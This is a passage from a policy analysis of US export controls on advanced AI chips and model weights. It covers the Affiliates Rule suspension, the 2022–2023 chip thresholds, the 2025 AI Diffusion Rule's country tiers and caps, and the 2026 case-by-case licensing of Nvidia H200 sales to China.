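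The two governments temporarily settled the dispute after talks in Kuala Lumpur later that month. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Caixin described the American suspension as fulfilling a commitment made at the talks.

The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) restored the old test effective 10 November 2025 and set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically a year later. In issuing the notice, BIS did not take account of public comments on the rule or argue that the rule had failed or cost too much.

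A few days before the rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a further notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

China announced its own extensions on the day BIS published the notice. In April 2025 it had prohibited exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that it would keep those controls suspended for another two months, during which exporters could apply for licences to supply the 16. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that China did the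 same for restrictions on 11 other American companies, a tariff and special port fees. Later that month, Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reported that China had extended until January 27 another suspension, which covered part of its dual-use controls on exports to the United States.

Both governments were therefore bargaining with restrictions on particular companies. The Affiliates Rule weakens one argument for controlling end users, which is that it gives less offence because it leaves ordinary trade with the country alone. A short list of military suppliers may cause only a limited dispute, but once the restrictions extend to thousands of subsidiaries, the other government may respond much as it would to a rule against the whole country.

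It is hard to tell exactly how much the ownership rule contributed to the dispute, because the two sides were also arguing about tariffs, shipping and earlier additions to the list. Still, the United States suspended the rule but kept its country-based licence requirement for advanced chips going to China throughout the truce. The ownership rule may have been easier to give up because it was new and exporters had barely adapted to it.

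The suspension does not affect companies that BIS has listed by name, so Inspur Group and its six listed subsidiaries remain under restrictions. The old test applies again to their unlisted affiliates. BIS still warns exporters that selling to a front or shell company acting for a listed party would probably break the law, and urges them to check that goods sold to an affiliate will not be passed on to the listed company.

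## Chip controls by country, from the 2022 China rule to the 2025 worldwide tiers

In October 2022, five months before it put Inspur on the Entity List, BIS restricted the most powerful AI chips for every buyer in China. The rule turned private letters that Nvidia and AMD had received that summer into a published requirement for all exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the earlier rules: BIS believed that military and intelligence services could use even a small number of advanced chips. If so, checking each customer offers limited protection, because a few diverted servers are enough to do harm.

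A rule of this kind needs a definition of the restricted chip, and chip designers can read the definition too.

### Chips built to fall below the threshold

In 2022 a chip needed a licence for China only if its performance reached 4,800 on the scale that BIS now calls TPP and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer rate matters because developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another.

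Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The table compares these chips with the later H20, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
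|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 had more than three times the threshold performance and still needed no licence, because it failed the other condition.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate, so that 4,800 TPP was enough by itself. That alone would have left another way out. A manufacturer could have divided one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and packaged them side by side. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density:

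performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and so a density of about 19. Since 2023, a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 has been in the most restricted class if its density is 5.92 or more. A less restricted class covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

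Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400 and its density was about 2.9, so it was outside both classes. It had 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which TPP does not measure. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

The thresholds still had an effect despite chip redesigns. The best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could buy without a licence fell from 15,800 TPP to 2,368 in a year. But BIS had to notice and respond to each new chip, and Chinese companies could lawfully stockpile chips in the meantime.

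Even the China rule depended partly on the buyer. Under a licence exception, exporters could send chips in the less restricted class, and more powerful ones not meant for data centers, if they gave BIS 25 days' notice. Congress had required similar notices for supercomputers in the 1990s. In January 2025 BIS said officials would check the buyer's ties to military or intelligence organisations, the chip's memory speed, and whether the buyer would link the chips into a cluster, and how large it would be.

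### More countries and a test of headquarters

In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement to two more country groups, D:1 and D:4, except for close allies that belonged to them. This brought in the Gulf states and much of Central Asia. According to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, BIS did so partly because it feared that chips would pass through these countries to China.

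BIS added the headquarters test to cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries that remained outside the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the test to 17 November 2023.

Even after these changes, a company with no Chinese parent in a country such as Malaysia could still buy any number of advanced chips without a licence. BIS might not learn that the chips were there, let alone who was renting them.

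In October 2024, BIS offered data centers in countries where a licence was needed a faster way to obtain chips. It extended to them its existing programme for *validated end users*, buyers that it approves in advance so that their suppliers need no licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that BIS could require a data center to improve its physical and computer security, keep out people who worked for listed companies, admit American inspectors, and limit the computing power it sold to customers of concern. A buyer in a restricted country could therefore obtain chips more easily by agreeing to such conditions, and BIS soon made this approach a central part of a worldwide rule.

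### Three groups of countries

BIS published that rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the most restricted class of chips to any country, but eased or removed that requirement for most countries. It also introduced a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Unlike the earlier rules, which focused on small quantities of chips going to a few countries, the 2025 rule focused on large quantities going anywhere, because training the most capable models takes a very large cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to know where such clusters were and who used them.

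Eighteen partners had the best terms. Ten were EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it chose places whose governments took measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company located and headquartered in one of them could receive chips without a licence once it certified that it would not pass them on to outsiders or rent them out for training the largest models.

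BIS kept its presumption of denial for the most restricted tier, which comprised Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these countries, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe.

The middle group contained every other country, more than 140 in all, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the other 17 members of the European Union. A Spanish company could buy chips for Madrid without a licence, while a Portuguese company buying for Lisbon was subject to the middle group's limits.

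BIS had written the headquarters test to stop Chinese companies from buying chips abroad, but the Diffusion Rule applied it worldwide. An Indian company, for example, could not get Germany's exemption by opening a data center in Frankfurt.

### The caps in H100s

For the middle group, BIS set limits in TPP. One H100 has about 15,800, so the limits convert as follows.

| Who the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
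|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the small-order exception, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
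| The same, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Nearly all the limits correspond to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials first set them in chips and then converted them to TPP. Newer chips would have used up the limits faster. For example, the national cap of 790 million TPP covers about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s.

The 50,000 chips were a total for three years. BIS would count only chips it licensed from 2025 onwards, and would stop counting any that broke or left the country. It would review license applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and with a policy of denial afterwards.

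Small orders needed no licence, so they did not count toward the cap. The buyer had to purchase directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within its yearly limit. For shipments of roughly 200 H100s or more, the exporter also had to notify BIS in advance.

The most far-reaching chip rule BIS had written would have allowed the sale described at the start, of 800 H100s to a Singapore company's data center in Malaysia, under this exception with some extra paperwork. The exception depended on who owned the chips, and the Singapore company had no Chinese parent. Its main customer could still have used all 800 from Beijing, unless the seller knew of a forbidden use such as weapons work.

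For larger buyers, BIS divided the validated end user programme in two. *National* validated end users could build in particular countries up to the limits in the table, which applied separately to each company and did not count against the country's cap. *Universal* validated end users had to have their headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen partners. With a single authorisation, they could build anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but they had to keep most of their chips at home or in partner countries:

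- No more than 25 percent of a company's total AI computing power could be outside the United States and the eighteen partners.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one middle-group country.
- An American company could have no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

BIS set each limit for national validated end users at about the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need a year earlier. The limit for early 2027 was 320,000 H100s, so BIS apparently expected leading developers to need about that many by early 2026.

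### A cloud company in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company had wanted to install 90,000 H100s, or about 1.42 billion TPP, near Kuala Lumpur by the end of 2025.

The company would have needed more than fifty years to buy the chips under the small-order exception. Ordinary licences would not have been enough either, because Malaysia's cap was 50,000 chips for all buyers together. The Malaysian government could have given security assurances in the hope of doubling the cap, but this one company would still have needed nine-tenths of the country's doubled three-year allowance.

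The company could instead have applied to become a national validated end user. Several departments would have reviewed the application, which had to disclose any dealings with governments or armed forces in the embargoed countries. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes security requirements equivalent to those of FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services. Any other firm running the machines would also have needed approval. Once approved, the company could have had all 90,000 chips by the fourth quarter of 2025.

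According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a validated end user in a middle-group country still needed permission to train a closed model with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, although it could adapt an existing one with a modest amount of further training. Running at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 90,000 H100s can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. The limit on chips would not have prevented such training, so BIS would have relied on the company's promise to comply. An inspector could not have verified compliance by counting servers.

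To put 90,000 H100s in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit, an American competitor with universal status would have needed the equivalent of about 1.3 million worldwide. It would have had to keep at least 650,000 of them in the United States and could have placed no more than 325,000 across the middle group. A smaller American company could have sought national status for its Malaysian site instead.

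The Diffusion Rule combined geography-based and risk-based control. A buyer's country determined whether it started with an exemption, a shared cap or a presumption of denial. In the middle group of countries, a buyer could then raise its limit substantially by making commitments on security, location and use. By 2027, a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips in one of these countries as all the buyers sharing the country's basic cap combined. No such commitment could give a company similar access in an embargoed country.

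### The case for tiers

BIS never enforced the rule, so the arguments about it rest on predictions. A week before enforcement was due to begin, the Carnegie Endowment defended the rule's basic structure but criticised much of the detail.

Its main argument was that smuggling moves when BIS restricts new countries. BIS had restricted chip exports to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS added Malaysia and Thailand to the list, Carnegie expected smugglers to move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. A worldwide rule with a middle tier would already apply wherever they went. The order of events fits this account but does not prove that the 2023 rule caused the move, since Southeast Asia was also building many data centers for commercial reasons. In November 2026 BIS added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries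 to the list.

A worldwide rule would also have addressed the risk that companies might lawfully build the largest AI clusters in countries that offered subsidies, looser regulation and cheaper labour but did not share American interests. Anti-smuggling measures do not address this risk, which Carnegie saw particularly in the Gulf states. The percentage limits on universal validated end users were aimed at it and would have applied even if no chip ever reached China.

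Carnegie preferred general tiers to separate agreements with each country because it doubted that officials could manage dozens of negotiations at once. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and it never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government.

But Carnegie wanted to place the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland in the top group, raise India's cap, and give countries an explicit way to move up. The rule let a government negotiate a doubled cap but did not mention promotion to the top group. Carnegie also proposed dropping the 7 percent limit, which it thought added little to security when the 25 percent limit already applied.

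It proposed that BIS tighten the limit on small orders by cutting the yearly allowance from 1,700 H100s to about 300, then doubling it annually for three years as chips improved. The concern was shell companies. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent, so openly connected subsidiaries would have shared one allowance. But thirty shells with no visible connection could have collected 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's entire three-year cap. With an allowance of 300, they could have collected 9,000.

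### The case against country caps

Shortly before BIS published the proposal, ITIF, another Washington think tank, attacked it in *Export Controls on AI Chips*. ITIF listed twenty favoured partners, including Poland and Switzerland, which were both left out of the final eighteen.

ITIF agreed that chips were reaching rivals of the United States through third countries, but it objected to capping chip sales to whole countries in response. It argued that BIS could watch the systems that matter for the most advanced models and leave other sales alone, because those systems contain between 100,000 and 400,000 chips, few companies can afford them, and some are large enough to see from space.

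The final rule resembled this proposal in exempting small orders and increasing scrutiny with size. But its country cap counted unrelated buyers together. Ten Indian companies buying 5,000 H100s each would have used up India's allowance, although each would have had only a twentieth of the chips in ITIF's smallest frontier system. ITIF had the better argument on this point. BIS answered that the cap would push such companies to seek validated status and accept the security conditions that come with it, which is reasonable for a large cloud provider but a heavy demand on a bank or a university.

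ITIF also expected the caps to be hard to administer. It gave the example of three American companies each applying to ship 10,000 chips to a country with an allowance of 25,000. The government would have to choose between them, and each company would need to know how much of the allowance was left. The final rule addressed some of these problems by requiring applicants to submit a firm purchase order, generally limiting licences to one year, and providing that BIS would publish how much of each cap remained. But its review policy set no order of priority among companies competing for the last part of an allowance.

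The most serious warning, from ITIF, was that customers refused American chips would buy from Chinese makers such as Biren and make up for the weaker chips by using more of them. ITIF predicted that many countries forced to choose between the United States and China would choose China, because only the United States was threatening to cut them off. These predictions depended on China having enough chips to sell. ITIF's figures put Nvidia's share of the world market for AI accelerators at between 70 and 95 percent, so most customers had little alternative in early 2025. The risk was greater over several years, since a fixed cap gives a growing country a reason to develop other suppliers before it reaches the limit.

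ITIF said that the 2025 rule overturned decades of policy aimed at particular end users and end uses. But the United States had already sorted every country into tiers for supercomputers in 1996. Unlike the 1996 tiers, the 2025 rule capped the total computing power that a friendly country could buy.

Some partners objected as well. Carnegie reported complaints from India and Israel about their exclusion from the top group.

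### From non-enforcement to removal

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it later, and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. BIS also complained that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", Kharon reported. The first objection was to the rule's many exceptions, and the second was to restricting buyers by country. The two objections conflict, because many of the exceptions were meant to let buyers in middle-group countries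 escape the limits on their countries.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. Its text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, including a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling on whether the announcement was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO, which decides such questions, found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce the rule was one and was covered by the law on congressional review.

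On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps, the small-order exception, the exemption for the eighteen partners and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored the licence requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide requirement. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, along with a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store them.

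## Licensing Nvidia's H200 for China, buyer by buyer

On 8 December 2025, almost seven months after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the worldwide tiers, the president announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. According to JD Supra, the US government would receive 25 percent in exchange. BIS wrote the policy into its regulations on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Officials now had to judge each buyer in China, the main target of the chip controls.

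### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. By the makers' specifications, Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, while AMD's MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000. The bureau therefore seems to have set both limits just above the MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well over the limit.

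The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. BIS tried to prevent more such designs by limiting the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

### What the exporter must certify

A qualifying chip still faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter certifies several things:

- The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
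- Exports of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the computing power that the same chip has supplied to customers in the United States since its launch.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and no military end user or party on the Entity List will buy them or use them remotely.
- The buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must describe the screening to BIS and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
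- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also will not let forbidden parties use those models remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before export.

The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

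The supply and volume conditions protect American customers but do not screen Chinese buyers. The volume condition is the only one that limits the total computing power China receives. It caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number delivered to American customers, which excludes any chip sold only in China. The cap could be generous for a popular chip, since a manufacturer that had delivered a million H200s to American customers could send 500,000 to China.

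### The route of the sale and the 25 percent payment

BIS eased its review only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The other arms-embargoed countries kept the presumption of denial, as did more powerful chips. The same H200 could therefore get very different treatment on its way to the same Chinese company:

| Sale of H200s | Review policy since January 2026 |
|---|---|
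| From the United States to the company in Shenzhen | Case by case |
| From a factory in Taiwan straight to Shenzhen | Presumption of denial |
| From a distributor in Singapore to Shenzhen | Presumption of denial |
| From the United States to the company's subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial |

BIS gave no reason for treating the Singapore subsidiary more harshly than its parent. The difference is hard to defend on security grounds, since American officials could probably inspect a data center in Singapore more easily than one in Shenzhen.

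The requirement to ship from the United States has a clearer purpose, which is to let the government tax the chips when they enter the country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an exporter has to bring the chips into the United States, have them tested and send them out again. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in roughly this class. Imports that help build up the American technology supply chain are exempt, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips on their way to China would presumably incur the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration replaced the announced fee with an import duty.

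Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The duty on those sales would be $600 million if customs valued the chips at their full selling price. The duty is the same whether the buyer is a game studio or a telecoms supplier with army contracts, so it doesn't separate safe buyers from dangerous ones, but it does give the government a financial interest in approving sales.

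### Licences granted and chips delivered

Licence decisions are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast used a power in the 2018 export control act to publish them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000.

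Far fewer chips arrived. Reuters reported in May that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August.

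By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, and total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. The officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy under American licenses had to stay outside the mainland.

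As a result, H200s piled up in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put the stockpile at about 600,000 chips. It also reports that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Five such deliveries would total 50,000 chips, or about 6 percent of the number BIS had approved by May.

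The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) describes a Chinese university's procurement result from October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. Even if that price included a heavy markup, Nvidia cannot have booked most of the stockpile as sales in that quarter, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it sold very little before then. Either Nvidia had not yet counted much of the stock as sold or the estimate is too high.

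On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the policy for months, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The January rule remained in place, and the Commerce Department was still citing it as the basis for its licensing days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify about the exports to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

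### Checking a buyer's ties to the military

Since so few chips arrived, the policy has so far tested how officials choose buyers much more than what buyers do with the chips.

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious national security review.

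The figures are less damning than they look, because most of the chips McGuire described as "sent to China" never got there. Some of the buyers were also added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's list. It relies on BIS's own definition of a military end user and on the Entity List, so BIS can accept Tencent as a customer even when the Pentagon classes it as a military company.

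That still weakens the case for buyer-by-buyer screening. Both departments have access to intelligence, yet they classify some of China's best-known companies differently. Nvidia has much less information. It can ask a Chinese customer about army contracts, but the customer has a strong incentive to deny them, and the exporter then certifies the answer to BIS.

The exporter's easiest check is the Entity List, but the government had largely stopped adding Chinese companies to it. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that Commerce had added none since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Chinese officials had told DeepSeek, among other companies, that it could buy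 some H200s. A company can therefore pass this check because the department kept it off the list for diplomatic reasons.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Mast's committee alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. If that is right, Nvidia's screening failed with its own intermediaries, which it should know better than it knows its customers' customers.

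Commerce responded to the November disclosures by citing the rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements". Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both may be true, since BIS can attach extra terms to a single licence, but the public has not seen those terms and so cannot judge them.

### Checking use after delivery

The laboratory test is the only independent check the rule requires, and it takes place before the chips leave the United States. It can show that an exporter is shipping a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but it provides no information about the customer.

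For what happens after delivery, BIS relies mostly on the buyer's statements to the exporter. The bureau says it will routinely verify the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not require inspections or regular reports on how the buyer uses the chips. If BIS did ask to inspect, it would probably meet the same obstacles it met with supercomputers in China in the 1990s. An inspector would learn more from customer account records than from counting machines, but the logs may look much the same whether a language model was trained for an army planning staff or for a bank.

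The condition on model weights is meant to control what the chips produce as well as who uses them. It is probably the hardest condition to enforce. Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, including the army. Read literally, the condition would require a cloud company to get BIS's permission before publishing any model it had trained on licensed H200s. To enforce this, BIS would have to show which chips had trained a given model, and a company that also owned other chips could say it had used those.

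### The case for selling

The simplest argument for allowing the sales is economic. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Chip companies can spend revenue from China on their next designs, and the United States would be selling a chip that is no longer Nvidia's best.

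Kessler gave a more strategic reason in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Developers use Nvidia's software to write programs for its chips, so switching suppliers means redoing much of that work. A Chinese company that can buy H200s has less reason to switch, while one that cannot will buy Chinese chips and help their makers improve them. If Chinese companies depended on Nvidia, Washington would also have something to withhold later. Huang took this view in April 2026, when he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

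Chinese officials held back H200s that their own companies badly wanted, apparently because they too expected the purchases to deepen dependence on American chips. This is the best evidence that the argument has some force, but it also shows the plan's weakness, because Beijing can simply stop the imports. H200 licences are also not the only way to keep Chinese customers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

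Supporters can also argue that lawful sales reduce the incentive to smuggle. Smugglers profit from the gap between the price abroad and the price in China, and a steady legal supply should narrow it. So far it has not. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. Beijing never let in enough chips to test the argument, but the price rise does show that an American licence cannot bring the price down by itself. The policy also does not help buyers of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain restricted. Sellers were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan.

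### Why civilian chips can help the military

The main argument against the policy is that computing power is interchangeable. Suppose a Chinese cloud company has 60,000 older chips, all busy with civilian work, and the army wants to rent 5,000 of them. To make room, the company would have to turn away paying customers. If it then buys 20,000 H200s for civilian use, it can move those customers to the new chips and rent 5,000 old ones to the army. The sale lets the army get its computing power, even though the army never uses an H200 and everything the exporter told BIS is true.

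Better screening of end uses would not prevent H200 sales from indirectly helping China's military. Even if BIS refused every company that does any military work, a purely civilian company with new H200s might stop renting capacity from a cloud provider, which could then sell that capacity to a military contractor. On this argument, the risk depends on the total amount of computing power in the country, which screening limits only if it turns most buyers away.

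The argument is weaker if the army already gets all the chips it asks for. Extra chips would then mostly go to civilian work that military orders would otherwise have displaced, and the army would gain little directly. BIS earlier reasoned that military and intelligence services could make use of even a small number of advanced chips. This partly supports the point, since an army that needs only a few thousand can probably get them somehow. But the army could still benefit from better models that civilian companies train on the H200s, and from the wider progress of Chinese AI.

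That wider progress was much of the concern at a House hearing in January 2026, where Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips freely. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), even lawmakers and witnesses who doubted that China was about to take the lead thought more American chips could advance its military ambitions.

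If the interchangeability argument is right, the volume condition matters more than all the customer screening. But BIS tied that limit to American sales of the same chip, which are unrelated to how much computing power would be dangerous in China. In six months, BIS approved more than seventeen times as many chips for China as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed India through ordinary licences in three years. Most or all of the chips approved for China were probably at least as powerful as the H100.

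## Controls on AI models and other AI technology

A licensed H200 chip has to pass through an American laboratory and Chinese customs before anyone in China can use it, and officials can stop it at either one. A trained AI model can reach China without going through either, because it is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer can copy and send over a network. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

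Most people who use a model never receive its weights. They type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). Controls based on geography are hard to apply to this kind of access because the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the questions and answers cross a border. Controls on end users are also hard to apply, because the provider may know little about a user beyond an email address.

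A government can try to control a model's weights, the dangerous material the model might write, or any access to the running model, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The United States has tried to control weights and, for 18 days in June 2026, access to running models. In October 2026, China proposed controls that leave out online access.

### The 2025 control on weights

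The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own classification number, 4E091. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the rule as the first export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule applied to closed models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A common approximation for the size of a training run is:

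training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model learns from. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold was easy to apply because a developer knows both numbers without investigating anyone. But it measured the computing used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a later model below the threshold could have matched the models the threshold originally covered.

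The control would hardly have affected ordinary users, because the weights of a model used through an API stay with the provider. It would have affected developers that wanted to install a copy of the weights in a foreign data center. A control on weights can also affect a developer's own staff, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*). Rozenshtein warned that controlling weights this way might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

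Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in the American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. The comparison fits models that anyone can download, but 4E091 did not cover them. A closed model is easier to control because one company holds the file and has commercial reasons to guard it. The main danger is theft, which a licence requirement does not prevent.

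BIS did not enforce 4E091, and it removed the control in November 2026 along with most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster notes.

### An order based on nationality

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block most help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems.

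Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind the government had used to restrict Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

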